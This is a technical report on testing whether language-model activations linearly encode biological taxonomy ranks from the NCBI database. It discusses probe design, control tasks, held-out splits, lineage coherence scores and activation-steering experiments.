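# Biological taxonomy as a test of linear hierarchy in language models

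## Taxonomic ranks, the NCBI database and model activations

Biological taxonomy names organisms and arranges them in nested groups. Every tiger is a cat, every cat is a carnivoran and every carnivoran is a mammal. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus gave the system its short series of levels in the eighteenth century, and biologists still use it, with additions. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a vast collection of it, and much of that text mentions what kind of creature something is. This report examines how such a model represents this knowledge, including whether a simple linear calculation on its internal vectors can recover an organism's class, order, family and genus, whether the vectors nest as the groups do, and why accuracy falls towards the bottom of the tree and for obscure organisms.

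No published study seems to have tested a text model's internal vectors at every level of the NCBI Taxonomy, the standard database. The evidence comes from related work on everyday animal words, question answering and models of DNA, and it applies only partly to the NCBI ranks.

### The ranks and the tiger's lineage

A taxon (plural taxa) is a named group of organisms, and its rank is its level in the classification. From broad to narrow, the main ranks are kingdom, phylum, class, order, family, genus and species. An organism's lineage is the chain of taxa that contain it. KEGG's *Panthera tigris altaica (Amur tiger)* (2014), an entry in a Japanese genome database, gives the lineage of the tiger, *Panthera tigris*, as Eukaryota, Metazoa, Chordata, Mammalia, Carnivora, Felidae, Panthera. The last four matter most below. Mammalia is the class of mammals. Carnivora is an order that includes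 dogs, bears and seals as well as cats. Felidae is the cat family, and Panthera is the genus that the tiger shares with the lion, the leopard and the jaguar.

A rank places a taxon relative to the taxa above and below it in the same lineage, but it does not measure anything that holds across lineages. Families need not be equally old or equally large, and they often aren't. The cat family has about forty living species, which descend from an ancestor that lived roughly eleven million years ago. The rove beetle family has more than 60,000 described species and a fossil record that reaches back to the Jurassic.

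Taxonomic classes do not divide biological diversity evenly. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, a study of how complex cells arose, labelled each species with its class in the NCBI Taxonomy, or with the closest relevant rank if it had no class. Because of the unevenness, the study then regrouped the resulting 317 classes by hand into 71 broader sets. An accuracy figure "at class rank" or "at family rank" is therefore an average over groups that may have little in common beyond their rank.

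Taxonomists also reclassify species. Wilson and Mittermeier (2009) record in *Panthera tigris (Linnaeus, 1758)* that Linnaeus named the tiger *Felis tigris* in 1758. According to *Tiger*, a page on the Finnish biodiversity portal Laji.fi, Pocock moved it to *Panthera* in 1929. This changed the tiger's genus but not its family. A language model may well have been trained on older text that puts the tiger in *Felis*.

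### The NCBI Taxonomy

The database belongs to the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), a United States government centre that archives DNA and protein sequences. Schoch (2011) describes it in *NCBI Taxonomy* as the source of names and classifications for every sequence that the American, European and Japanese archives share. When a laboratory submits a sequence from a new organism, NCBI's curators choose one current name based on published work and outside opinion. The public pages show only taxa with at least one public sequence, so a well-described beetle that nobody has sequenced does not appear.

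Every entry, or node, has a permanent number. One file in the download pairs each node's number with that of its parent, so a program can recover a lineage by looking up each parent in turn until it reaches the root. Because a node has exactly one parent, any two groups in the tree either nest or do not overlap. The tree therefore cannot record a hybrid's descent from two species. For example, NCBI lists the cross between a lion and a tiger as *Panthera leo x Panthera tigris*, ranks it as a species and places it under *Panthera* alongside the lion and the tiger, so only its name shows that it descends from both.

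That entry also gives the full lineage, which has 27 taxa from "cellular organisms" down to Panthera, many more than the list of main ranks. For example, Theria, Eutheria, Boreoeutheria and Laurasiatheria lie between Mammalia and Carnivora. Some intermediate taxa have a minor rank, such as suborder or subfamily, and others are unranked clades (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). The number of parent-to-child steps from one main rank to the next therefore varies, with five from Mammalia to Carnivora, two from Carnivora to Felidae and two from Felidae to Panthera. Under the hypothesis of orthogonal nesting, a taxon's vector is its parent's vector plus a step at right angles to it, so anyone testing this must first decide whether the "parent" of Carnivora is Laurasiatheria or Mammalia.

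Experts agree less about the intermediate groups than about the main ranks, at least for this animal. The *Panthera tigris* entry in the American Society of Mammalogists' Mammal Diversity Database gives the tiger the same order, family and genus as NCBI does. But it puts an infraorder, Aeluroidea, and a superfamily, Feloidea, between the suborder Feliformia and the family, and it has Placentalia where NCBI has Eutheria.

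NCBI states in its disclaimer that its taxonomy database is "not an authoritative source for nomenclature or classification". The guide *Taxonomy Identifiers (TaxId) for Biodiversity Genomics* describes the classification as the curators' best estimates and notes that it contains many polytomies, which are nodes where several branches meet because the order in which they split is unresolved. Two sister families in the tree may therefore be more or less closely related than the tree implies.

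The tree also changes constantly. NCBI regenerates the download files every hour, Schoch notes, and separate files list the entries that curators have merged or deleted. NCBI (2024) announced new higher-level classifications for birds, budding yeasts, prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, whose cells lack a nucleus) and viruses, and said that no names at or below species level would change, except among viruses. In February 2025, NCBI (2025) replaced "superkingdom", until then the highest rank, with "domain" for Archaea, Bacteria and Eukaryota, and at first left the viruses with no rank. The copy of the tree at DDBJ, the Japanese sequence archive, now labels the viruses "acellular root". Bacteria and archaea have also gained kingdoms. A DNA-modelling paper of 2026, discussed below, still begins its lineages at superkingdom.

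Official virus names can differ greatly from ordinary usage. INSDC's notice *NCBI Taxonomy* (2024) announced two-part species names for about 3,000 viruses. The virus commonly called HIV-1 is now listed below a species named *Lentivirus humimdef1*. A model trained mostly on older text would have learned much about the virus but might never have encountered that name. Little of this affects the tiger. Still, a researcher who scores a model against NCBI has to use a single release of the database and report which one, because otherwise some apparent errors will only reflect out-of-date training text.

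### Level sizes and sampling

In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) built TaxoGlimpse, a set of questions about ten taxonomies. For biology, they counted the taxa in the September 2023 release of the NCBI database and kept seven levels, ignoring the intermediate groups. Language models did worse towards the bottom of most of the ten taxonomies.

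| Level | Tiger's taxon | Taxa in September 2023 (Sun and colleagues) | Ratio to the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superkingdom, kingdom or high-level clade | Metazoa | 53 | |
| Phylum | Chordata | 309 | 5.8 |
| Class | Mammalia | 514 | 1.7 |
| Order | Carnivora | 1,859 | 3.6 |
| Family | Felidae | 10,215 | 5.5 |
| Genus | Panthera | 107,615 | 10.5 |
| Species | *Panthera tigris* | 2,069,560 | 19.2 |

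Species make up 94 per cent of the total of 2,190,125. The ratios in the last column, calculated from the counts, show that the tree does not widen at a steady rate. There are fewer than two classes per phylum on average, so many phyla must have a single class or none, which makes telling classes apart nearly the same task as telling phyla apart. The number of possible answers grows tenfold from family to genus, and that increase alone could explain a fall in accuracy between the two ranks.

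Averages also hide large differences between the branches of life. As of 24 May 2026, GenomeNet's *Taxonomy summary*, a Japanese conversion of the NCBI files, listed 1,638,401 species of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), 548,185 of bacteria, 88,345 of viruses and 13,606 of archaea. A eukaryotic genus holds about 13 species on average and a bacterial genus about 94. Bacteria have 190 phyla and only 207 classes. Archaea have 132 families, compared with 9,838 for eukaryotes.

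These numbers reflect what laboratories have sequenced rather than the full range of life. In 2020 the database held about 17 per cent of the described species of invertebrates and fungi, but nearly all described species of bacteria. Around the same time, about 460,000 of the entries ranked as species had formal names and more than 1.3 million did not. An entry without a formal name may be listed as a genus name followed by "sp." and a strain code.

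Koludarov and Rost (2026) ran into both problems in *TaxEmbed*, when they turned the tree of cellular life into a set of vectors. They kept 1,102,163 named taxa from the June 2026 release, about half the number the raw counts suggest. About 80 per cent of these are eukaryotes and 0.6 per cent are archaea, and they warn that such sparse coverage limits any claim about a single domain. The informal entries are nearly useless for testing a text model, because a strain code that occurs in one sequence record gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

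### WordNet and GTDB as alternatives

Much of the existing work on hierarchy in language models takes its labels from WordNet, Princeton University's database of English words. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and links each set to a more general one. Its chain for the tiger includes big cat, feline, carnivore, placental mammal, mammal and vertebrate, and ends at "entity". This overlaps with the biological lineage, but the categories are those of English speakers, and some, such as "big cat", are not taxa. WordNet also allows more than one parent. For example, a dog is both a canine and a domestic animal. Most of its animal words are common enough for a model to have seen them often in training. Good results on WordNet animals are therefore evidence about familiar concepts, but only weak evidence about the ten thousand families in the NCBI tree.

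The Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB) also differs from NCBI. Its curators classify bacteria and archaea from their genomes and adjust the ranks so that taxa at the same rank show a similar degree of evolutionary divergence. This rank normalisation corrects, for prokaryotes, the unevenness that the cats and rove beetles illustrate. The tenth release covers 715,230 bacterial and 17,245 archaeal genomes. GTDB still depends on NCBI. According to *GTDB release 10*, it takes all its genomes from NCBI's assembly archive and its initial species assignments from the NCBI Taxonomy.

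GTDB would suit a study of whether a model's geometry follows evolutionary distance, since its ranks are more consistent in meaning across groups. It has drawbacks for a text model. It contains no animals or plants, which excludes the tiger, and it gives groups without Latin names placeholder names that seldom appear in prose. *SILVA in 2026* reports that the ribosomal RNA database SILVA has partly adopted the use of such placeholders.

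### Tokens, activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Tiger" is likely to be one token. A rare Latin name usually breaks into several, each with its own vector, so a researcher who wants a single vector for the species has to choose among them. Researchers commonly use the vector of the name's last token, because in most current models a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

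The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current vector. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. At the first layer, the activation for "tiger" mostly reflects the word itself. At later layers it also reflects the sentence, so the activations for "tiger" in a zoology text and in a golfer's name can differ.

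After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by multiplying the final activation *h* by a matrix *U*, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product *Uh* gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of *U* is a vector of the same length as *h*, so researchers can look for taxonomic geometry in either the activations, which vary with context, or the rows of *U*, which are fixed. Studies differ in which they measure, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

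A linear probe is a classifier trained on a language model's activations to predict a label, here a taxon, while the model stays frozen. For each taxon *k*, the probe has a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and it computes the score *w · h + b* from the activation vector *h*. The taxon with the highest score is the prediction. If a probe for Felidae works on cats outside its training set, some direction in the activation space separates cats from the other families. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might predict the family by combining scattered clues, even if the model does not represent it in any simple form. Even so, with activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe for all 10,215 families has about 42 million weights to fit.

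Some DNA models are a separate case because their developers built the taxonomic tree into them. In *RAGenome*, Marin, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) gave their model each species' NCBI lineage as an input, with one learned vector per rank placed end to end, so humans and mice share the vectors down to class and differ from order onwards. Koludarov and Rost likewise trained their vectors directly on ancestor-descendant pairs from the NCBI tree. A text model is instead trained on sentences, a few of which state that the tiger belongs to the Felidae, while most only mention stripes, forests or zoos. Marin and colleagues also froze their model and trained a small classifier on its output, but that classifier had two convolutional layers and located genes rather than predicting taxa.

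### The tree as a test of hierarchy

The NCBI Taxonomy is attractive for this question because each taxon has only one parent. If the tiger is in Panthera, it is also in Felidae, without exception, so a researcher can check whether a model's vectors reflect the same implication. In WordNet, dog has two parents, so there is no single step from parent to child to measure.

The depth of the taxonomy also helps in testing claims about nesting. Two levels, such as animals and mammals, provide only one step to test. The main NCBI ranks provide six, and the intermediate groups add many more, so researchers can check whether a pattern that holds from class to order also holds from family to genus. The uneven size of the ranks complicates this comparison, but researchers can match taxa by number of members.

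Taxonomists and database curators placed the tiger in Felidae for reasons unrelated to language models, so nobody can shape the categories to fit the model's vectors. However, the labels can change, and the classification of some groups is uncertain. It would be prudent to start with well-settled branches such as the mammals, and to treat a disagreement between model and database in a disputed group as weak evidence.

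The spelling of many genus and family names reveals their place in the tree, which could seriously mislead any probe. Names also differ in how often they appear in text. The tiger appears in children's books, newspapers and advertisements, while many species in the same database hardly occur outside a sequence record. Sun and colleagues searched Google for the exact names of 100 random entries from each of their ten taxonomies, and based on the results they classed NCBI's as specialised, far from familiar shopping categories. Within NCBI's taxonomy, frequency does not strictly follow rank. Most educated readers have heard of the genus Panthera, but not of some entire orders of mites and bacteria. A researcher can begin to separate the effect of depth from the effect of rarity by comparing famous and obscure taxa at the same rank.

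## What it takes to show that a rank is linearly decodable

A rank counts as linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict an organism's taxon at that rank better than suitable controls can, for organisms absent from the probe's training set. High accuracy is easy to obtain, and its significance depends on which organisms are held out and which controls are used. Studies of hierarchy in language models differ widely on both.

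### One probe for each rank

The test needs a separate probe for class, order, family and genus. If the training set covers *K* families, the family probe's weight vectors form the rows of a matrix *W*, one per family, and its constants form a list *b*. One formula then gives all *K* scores,

*z* = *Wh* + *b*,

and the softmax probability of each family is

*p*(family *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

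Training adjusts *W* and *b* to raise the probability of the correct family, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used this formula to predict parts of speech.

A researcher could instead train one yes-or-no classifier per family, but *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that such classifiers separated a given class from all the others less efficiently than a multi-class probe did. In a multi-class probe, adding the same vector to every row of *W* leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only differences between rows, such as Felidae minus Canidae, therefore have a fixed meaning, so the Felidae row alone is not "the direction for cats".

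The linear probes in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) use ridge regression, which has an exact solution: (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*. Each row of *X* is an activation, each row of *Y* has a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, and *λ* sets the penalty. The size of the matrix to invert doesn't depend on the number of labels, which would help at genus rank. The study also trained a small neural network on the same activations. If such a network clearly beats the linear probe on unseen organisms, the activations probably hold the information in a non-linear form.

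The activation *h* should come from the same layer and token position for every organism, typically the last token of the name. The surrounding sentence should also be the same, and it must not contain the answer. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) probed a text model for plant taxonomy with four prompts, two of which named the correct taxon. Good results on those two would show only that an activation can encode a word from its own sentence. The other two prompts, a question without its answer and the bare species name, are fairer tests of what the model has learned. The choice of layer can also inflate the result. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and if a researcher tries them all and reports the best test score, that score will be partly due to luck. It is safer to choose the layer on one set of organisms and report accuracy on another.

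Accuracy then needs to be compared with chance, which is 1/*K* for uniform guessing among *K* taxa, and with the accuracy of always predicting the largest taxon. Always predicting "eukaryote" would be right 72 per cent of the time on the species counts in the GenomeNet summary, although chance among eukaryotes, bacteria, viruses and archaea is 25 per cent. Averaging accuracy over taxa, so that a small taxon counts as much as a large one, removes this advantage. To compare ranks with different numbers of taxa, researchers can also rescale accuracy as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). An accuracy of 0.40 then falls to 0.25 with five taxa but stays at about 0.40 with 300.

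### Control tasks

A linear probe can memorise its training labels, even if they are random. In a space of *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can reproduce almost any two-way labelling of a set of comfortably fewer than 2*d* points. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so if a researcher labelled 5,000 species "cat" or "not a cat" by tossing a coin, some direction would almost certainly fit every label.

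Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this capacity. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer was barely more accurate on the real labels (97.3) but memorised the random ones much better (92.8), so its selectivity was only 4.5. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe's matrix to rank 10, which leaves it fewer independent directions, its accuracy on the real labels fell only to 97.0 and its selectivity rose to 33.0.

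This control needs changing for taxonomy. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a probe can learn a word's random label only if the word occurs in the training set, and on all other words it can do no better than chance. If no test species appears in training, a control that labels each species at random will therefore always score at chance. It is still useful for detecting leaks, because accuracy well above the baseline would probably mean that the same organism is in both the training and the test set. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for a task with a baseline of 0.500 averaged between 0.498 and 0.502 over repeated shuffles.

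A more informative control gives random labels to groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two such controls for probes that predict whether a step in a model's reasoning can produce the right answer. Earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a step's position. One control gives all steps at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the steps at each position. The real probes beat the shuffle control in all 50 cases at the layers in the main analysis.

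Both designs carry over to taxonomy. In the first, the researcher assigns each genus a random family, so that the lion, leopard and jaguar might all be labelled "Formicidae", the ant family, and tests whether the probe gives the tiger the same label. A probe that recognises *Panthera* will pass, so the gap between accuracy on the real families and accuracy on this control measures how much the probe recovers beyond the genus. In the second, the researcher shuffles family labels among the species of each order. A probe trained on these labels can still recognise a carnivoran, but it can do no better than predict the most common carnivoran family. If the probe trained on the real labels is no more accurate than this control, it has recovered only the order.

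Low selectivity is hard to interpret, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48 per cent accuracy on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below the real task, for the method that its other tests had suggested was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks, that the representation cannot help with random labels. If an activation clearly identifies the word, any mapping from words to labels becomes easier to learn. Similarly, a model that represents the genus *Panthera* very clearly would make the random-family control easier and so lower the family probe's selectivity, even though the activations might represent the family well. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly treats the source of a probe's success as unknown when selectivity is low.

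Another measure, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Random labels take many bits because no short rule produces them. The measure could help at deep ranks, because it reflects both how much data a probe needs and how accurate it finally becomes.

### Which organisms to hold out

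Suppose the test organism is the tiger. The table shows how the claim changes with the organisms that the researcher removes from training.

| Removed from training | Example | Ranks an ordinary probe can test | Claim that success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random species | The tiger, but not the lion or leopard | Genus and above | The activation of an unseen species resembles those of its relatives |
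| Whole genera within known families | All of *Panthera*, but not *Felis* or *Lynx* | Family and above | The family has a direction that holds across its genera |
| A whole branch | All mammals | Ranks above the branch only | A pattern learned in one part of the tree carries over to another |

With a random split, the probe can assign the tiger to Felidae because the tiger's activation is close to the lion's. This shows that the model represents the two species similarly, but it does not require any feature common to cats in general. Removing every *Panthera* species from the training set rules out this explanation. If the probe still assigns the tiger to Felidae after training on house cats, lynxes and pumas, the model linearly encodes the family itself, or at least some trait that its members share.

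If all mammals are removed from the training data, an ordinary classifier cannot learn to predict Mammalia, however much data it has on other taxa. It chooses among the rows of *W*, which has rows only for taxa in the training labels, so Mammalia is not an option. Adding an empty row would not help, because without positive examples training would only push its score down. Failure on Mammalia would therefore result from the classifier's setup and would not be evidence about the language model. The probe could still place the tiger in Chordata, since fish and birds supply examples of that phylum.

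A sensible rule for an ordinary probe is to hold out groups one rank below the rank under test: orders for the class probe, families for the order probe, genera for the family probe and species for the genus probe. This rule excludes taxa that contain only one such group. The red panda's family, for example, has only one living genus, which leaves no unseen living genus to test on. The rule also means that evidence at genus rank always comes from close relatives, often with nearly identical descriptions in text, while evidence at class rank can come from animals as different as bats and whales. Accuracies at the two ranks are therefore not directly comparable, even when the number of taxa is the same.

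Duplicates can undermine any of these splits. The Amur tiger, a subspecies of tiger, has its own entry in the NCBI database, and every well-known species has at least one common name as well as a Latin one. All of a species' names and subspecies need to stay on the same side of the split. Even then, the spelling of a Latin name can reveal its genus.

### Whole lineages

The probes for different ranks are separate, so their predictions can contradict each other. Suppose that for the tiger, the order probe gives Carnivora a score of 2.1 and Primates 1.7, while the family probe gives Hominidae (great apes and humans) 1.5 and Felidae (cats) 1.3. Together, the probes place the tiger in the order Carnivora and the family Hominidae, which is impossible because Hominidae belongs to Primates. Each probe could still have a respectable average accuracy.

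Two scores describe this. Let *y*ᵢᵣ be the true taxon of organism *i* at rank *r*, let *ŷ*ᵢᵣ be the prediction, and let square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. Whole-lineage accuracy over *N* organisms is

*A* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πᵣ [*ŷ*ᵢᵣ = *y*ᵢᵣ],

which counts an organism only if every rank is correct. Tan and colleagues use this score under the name hierarchical consistent accuracy. It cannot exceed the accuracy at the worst rank. Despite its name, it does not isolate consistency, because a prediction of Carnivora, Ursidae and *Ursus* for the tiger is coherent but partly wrong. Coherence needs its own score:

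*C* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πᵣ [parent(*ŷ*ᵢᵣ) = *ŷ*ᵢ,ᵣ₋₁],

where the product runs over every tested rank except the highest, *r* − 1 is the next tested rank up, and "parent" means the ancestor at that rank. *C* is always at least as high as *A*. A large gap between them would indicate that the probes mistake whole lineages for one another, and a low *C* that they fail independently.

A model can have high average accuracy across ranks and still get many whole lineages wrong. Tan and colleagues tested the language component of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's open model, on 200 bird species at four taxonomic levels. It answered 89.9 per cent of the levels correctly on average but got the whole lineage right for only 66.3 per cent of the species. If errors at the four levels were independent, that average would give at most 65.4 per cent (0.899 to the fourth power), so the model's answers were scarcely more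 coherent than four unrelated ones. They also report more lenient scores, such as the longest unbroken run of correct levels and the share of adjacent pairs that are both correct.

Tan and colleagues also come closest to probing every rank. Their plant set, from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, has 4,271 species in 1,702 genera, 286 families, 85 orders, 14 classes and 5 phyla. The same model got 64.2 per cent of plant lineages entirely right when answering multiple-choice questions. Linear classifiers trained on its deeper layers, one for each level, were almost perfectly consistent, even when the input was only the species name. They conclude that the model encodes the taxonomy well but cannot decode it.

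That conclusion depends on how the species were split between training and test, which the paper's main text does not describe for these probes. With 1,702 genera for 4,271 species, many genera probably have only one species, and a probe cannot predict the genus of such a species unless it trained on that species. A near-perfect score down to genus would therefore be unlikely on unseen species. If the probes had already trained on the test names, memorisation could account for much of the result, since activations in a model of this size have roughly 3,600 dimensions. The experiment is good evidence that the activations distinguish thousands of plant names, but weaker evidence that they group those names by family.

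Researchers could also force the predictions to agree, for example by choosing the lineage with the highest total score. In the invented tiger example, Carnivora and Felidae total 3.4 while Primates and Hominidae total 3.2, so they would choose the correct lineage. This is a good way to classify organisms, but the agreement would come from the tree the researchers supplied, so it could not count as a finding about the model.

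### Linear Hierarchical Encoding

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of unseen classes by learning a relation instead of a list of classes. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, uses one linear map for each step of the tree, from a child such as "dolphin" to its parent, "Cetacea". It then derives a vector for each parent from the activation of the parent's own name.

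The child's representation *s* is the activation of the last token of its name at an earlier layer, layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. The parent's representation *o* is the average over the tokens of its name at a later layer, here layer 21. What the model computes between the two is not linear, but the method approximates it by

*R*(*s*) = *Ws* + *b*.

To find *W*, the researchers calculate how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. They average the resulting matrices over eight training pairs. The constant *b* is the average of what remains of the output after the linear part is subtracted.

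The next step is to invert the map. The inverse, *R*†(*o*) = *W*†(*o* − *b*), takes a parent's activation and estimates a child activation that the map would send to it. Since *W* shrinks many directions nearly to zero, an exact inverse would greatly magnify noise, so *W*† inverts only the strongest directions and drops the rest. The concept vector *v*(*c*) is the average of the inverse's outputs over the examples with parent *c*, scaled to length one. For a new child with activation *a*, the predicted parent is the one whose concept vector has the largest inner product with *a*.

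A parent can thus get a vector even if the map was trained on a different part of the tree. However, the method depends on how the model represents the parent's name, so unlike a probe, it could not find a signature for Felidae in a model that had never encountered the word "Felidae".

Sakata and colleagues applied it to four open models and five subjects: places, people, organisations, research topics and organisms. Their organism tree comes from an existing set of WordNet words, which they arranged by Linnaean rank. It has 6, 87 and 461 nodes at successive depths below the root. In the examples they print, the lowest nodes are everyday words such as "panther" and "dolphin", the next level up has orders such as Carnivora, and the top has broad groups such as mammals and fish. If those examples are typical, the tree covers class and order for familiar animals but has no separate levels for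 family and genus.

Before testing, the researchers discarded every pair that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice quiz with five worked examples, which removes most cases of missing knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 48 of the 87 nodes at the middle depth and 389 of the 461 at the lowest. The experiments used the same quiz format, in which the animal's name comes before its own list of options, so the name's activation cannot contain information from that list. The researchers then split each tree into training and test sets at the top level. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. For organisms, the same rule means training on some of the six top groups and testing on the others.

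On Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached an accuracy of 0.72 for organisms. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reached 0.55, and averaging the activations of each parent's children gave 0.44. Because a support vector machine cannot predict unseen labels, Sakata and colleagues included some of the test data in its training, which gave it an advantage. Organisms had the third-highest accuracy of the five subjects, below organisations (0.93) and people (0.89) and above places (0.68) and research topics (0.52).

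The figure of 0.72 shows that a rule learned in one part of the animal kingdom can work in another, which is stronger evidence than most probes provide. Its size is harder to judge because it is an average over levels, and choosing among at most six top groups is much easier than choosing among dozens of orders. The same average could therefore come from very different pairs of accuracies. The appendix plots chance-corrected accuracy at each depth but doesn't list the values, and the tree is too shallow to trace a decline from class to genus. Sakata and colleagues also chose the layers and the number of inverted directions using the average of the two scores they report. If they did so on the test items, the results will be somewhat too high.

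Two of their examples show the incoherence described above. The method correctly put the dolphin in Cetacea (whales and dolphins) but then chose fish instead of mammals as the next group up. It also put the Chinese city of Leping in India, but got the next two levels, Eastern Asia and Asia, right. Both earn partial credit in the average, one level out of two for the dolphin and two out of three for Leping, although neither is usable as a lineage.

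#### How many dimensions the hierarchy occupies

When Sakata and colleagues varied the number of directions that *W*† inverts, results averaged over all subjects peaked at roughly 150 to 250 directions, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. This suggests that most of the activation is unnecessary for the task, and they take it as evidence that hierarchy occupies a small subspace. But truncation helps almost any noisy inverse, and a map estimated from eight pairs is likely to be noisy, so the peak partly reflects the method. The count also covers the cues for an entire step of the tree, so it doesn't show how many dimensions each taxon uses.

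The maps for different subjects use different subspaces, which overlap less when the subject changes, but the arrangements inside them seem similar. Concept vectors cluster by branch and, within a branch, often separate by depth. To compare shapes without matching individual points, Sakata and colleagues used persistent homology, which records how clusters merge and loops form as balls drawn around the points grow. By this measure, the average distance between two hierarchical subjects was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical subject and nouns from ordinary text such as film reviews.

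The baseline weakens that last comparison because its nouns were activations taken directly from the model, while the hierarchical points had gone through the inverse map, averaging and scaling to length one. Some of the difference may therefore come from the processing. Nouns assigned arbitrary parents and put through the same steps would make a better baseline.

### From decodable to used

Researchers often want to conclude more than that a taxon is decodable. They want to say that the model represents the taxon, and that it uses this representation when it answers questions. The argument has five premises:

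1. A linear readout predicts the taxon of unseen organisms better than controls do.
2. Its success comes from something the model learned, and not from spelling, the prompt or the probe's own training.
3. The readout detects membership of the taxon and not merely a trait that usually accompanies it.
4. Changing the activation along the readout's direction changes the model's answer in the expected way.
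5. The model relies on this direction when nobody interferes.

Decodability needs only premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 take the argument to "represented", and the last two to "used".

Sakata and colleagues provide good evidence that prediction beats the baseline, though only for a small tree of familiar animals. It is less clear whether this success comes from learned taxonomic knowledge. They mainly compare their method with two other methods of finding directions, which doesn't show how well a model that had learned nothing would do. One could test this by running the same procedure on a network with random weights, or on spelling alone. Their cross-subject test is also a reason for caution, because maps trained on one subject often stayed fairly accurate on another. This suggests that part of the success comes from a general association between a name and its category. Such an association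 would still be knowledge, but it need not have a specific taxonomic structure.

It is harder to separate a taxon from its usual traits. Most cats are solitary hunters with whiskers and retractable claws, and a direction for those traits would generalise to held-out genera almost as well as a direction for Felidae. The best test organisms are those that resemble members of a different lineage. Hyenas look like dogs but are closer to cats, and the extinct thylacine looked like a wolf but was a marsupial. The method labelled the dolphin a fish, as one would expect if its top-level direction partly reflected life in the sea. Testing a few dozen such animals could establish whether it does, which one printed example cannot.

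For the question of influence, Sakata and colleagues edited the activations. To move a child from parent *c* to parent *c*′, they changed the last token of its name at every layer by

*h* ← *h* + *β*‖*h*‖(*v*(*c*′) − *v*(*c*)),

where *β* sets the strength. They counted a success if the model then gave *c*′ a higher probability than *c*. For organisms on Llama 3.1 8B this worked in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for directions from the support vector machine and 18 per cent for averaging. The directions that decoded best in this model were also the ones that changed its answers most often. The criterion is fairly lenient, since *c*′ only has to overtake *c* and need not become the model's preferred answer.

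The other models do not follow this pattern. The table gives the organism results for two prompts, one with the list of options and one with a plain sentence of the form "dolphin is a".

| Model | Accuracy, options | Intervention success, options | Accuracy, sentence | Intervention success, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
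| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The table uses a different set of filtered items for each model. On the items common to all four models, with the list of options, Qwen3 14B had an accuracy of 0.80 and an intervention success of 0.12, while Llama 3.1 8B had 0.75 and 0.53. Qwen3 14B's parent groups were at least as easy to decode, but editing them had little effect on its answers. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the features behind its predictions may not be linear. The sentence prompt makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because with that prompt Qwen3 14B's intervention success rises to 0.47 while its accuracy stays close to 0.80. The list of options puts much more text between the animal's name and the answer, which may weaken the edit's effect. Whatever the cause, an intervention that fails with one prompt is poor evidence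 that the model never uses the direction.

Better decoding does not guarantee better control, because a direction can carry information about a group without having much influence on what the model says about it. For Qwen3 14B with the sentence prompt, directions from simple averaging had a decoding accuracy of only 0.48 yet changed the answer in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for Linear Hierarchical Encoding, though this difference is within the variation between runs. The gap between decoding and control is clearer across subjects. Maps trained on one subject could often decode another, but interventions with them worked much less often, and for some pairs hardly ever.

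A smaller experiment had a similar outcome. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for sets of internal features that act together when Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gives the class, order and family of 26 animals. An animal's class set was generally part of its order set, which was part of its family set. A tree built from the overlaps between family sets was very accurate for classes but had notable mistakes at order and family. Attempts to steer the model's answers with these sets performed poorly, and the researchers left the result out of their main paper because the model made errors on the task. Those errors also make the failure to steer hard to interpret, since the answers were unreliable before any steering.

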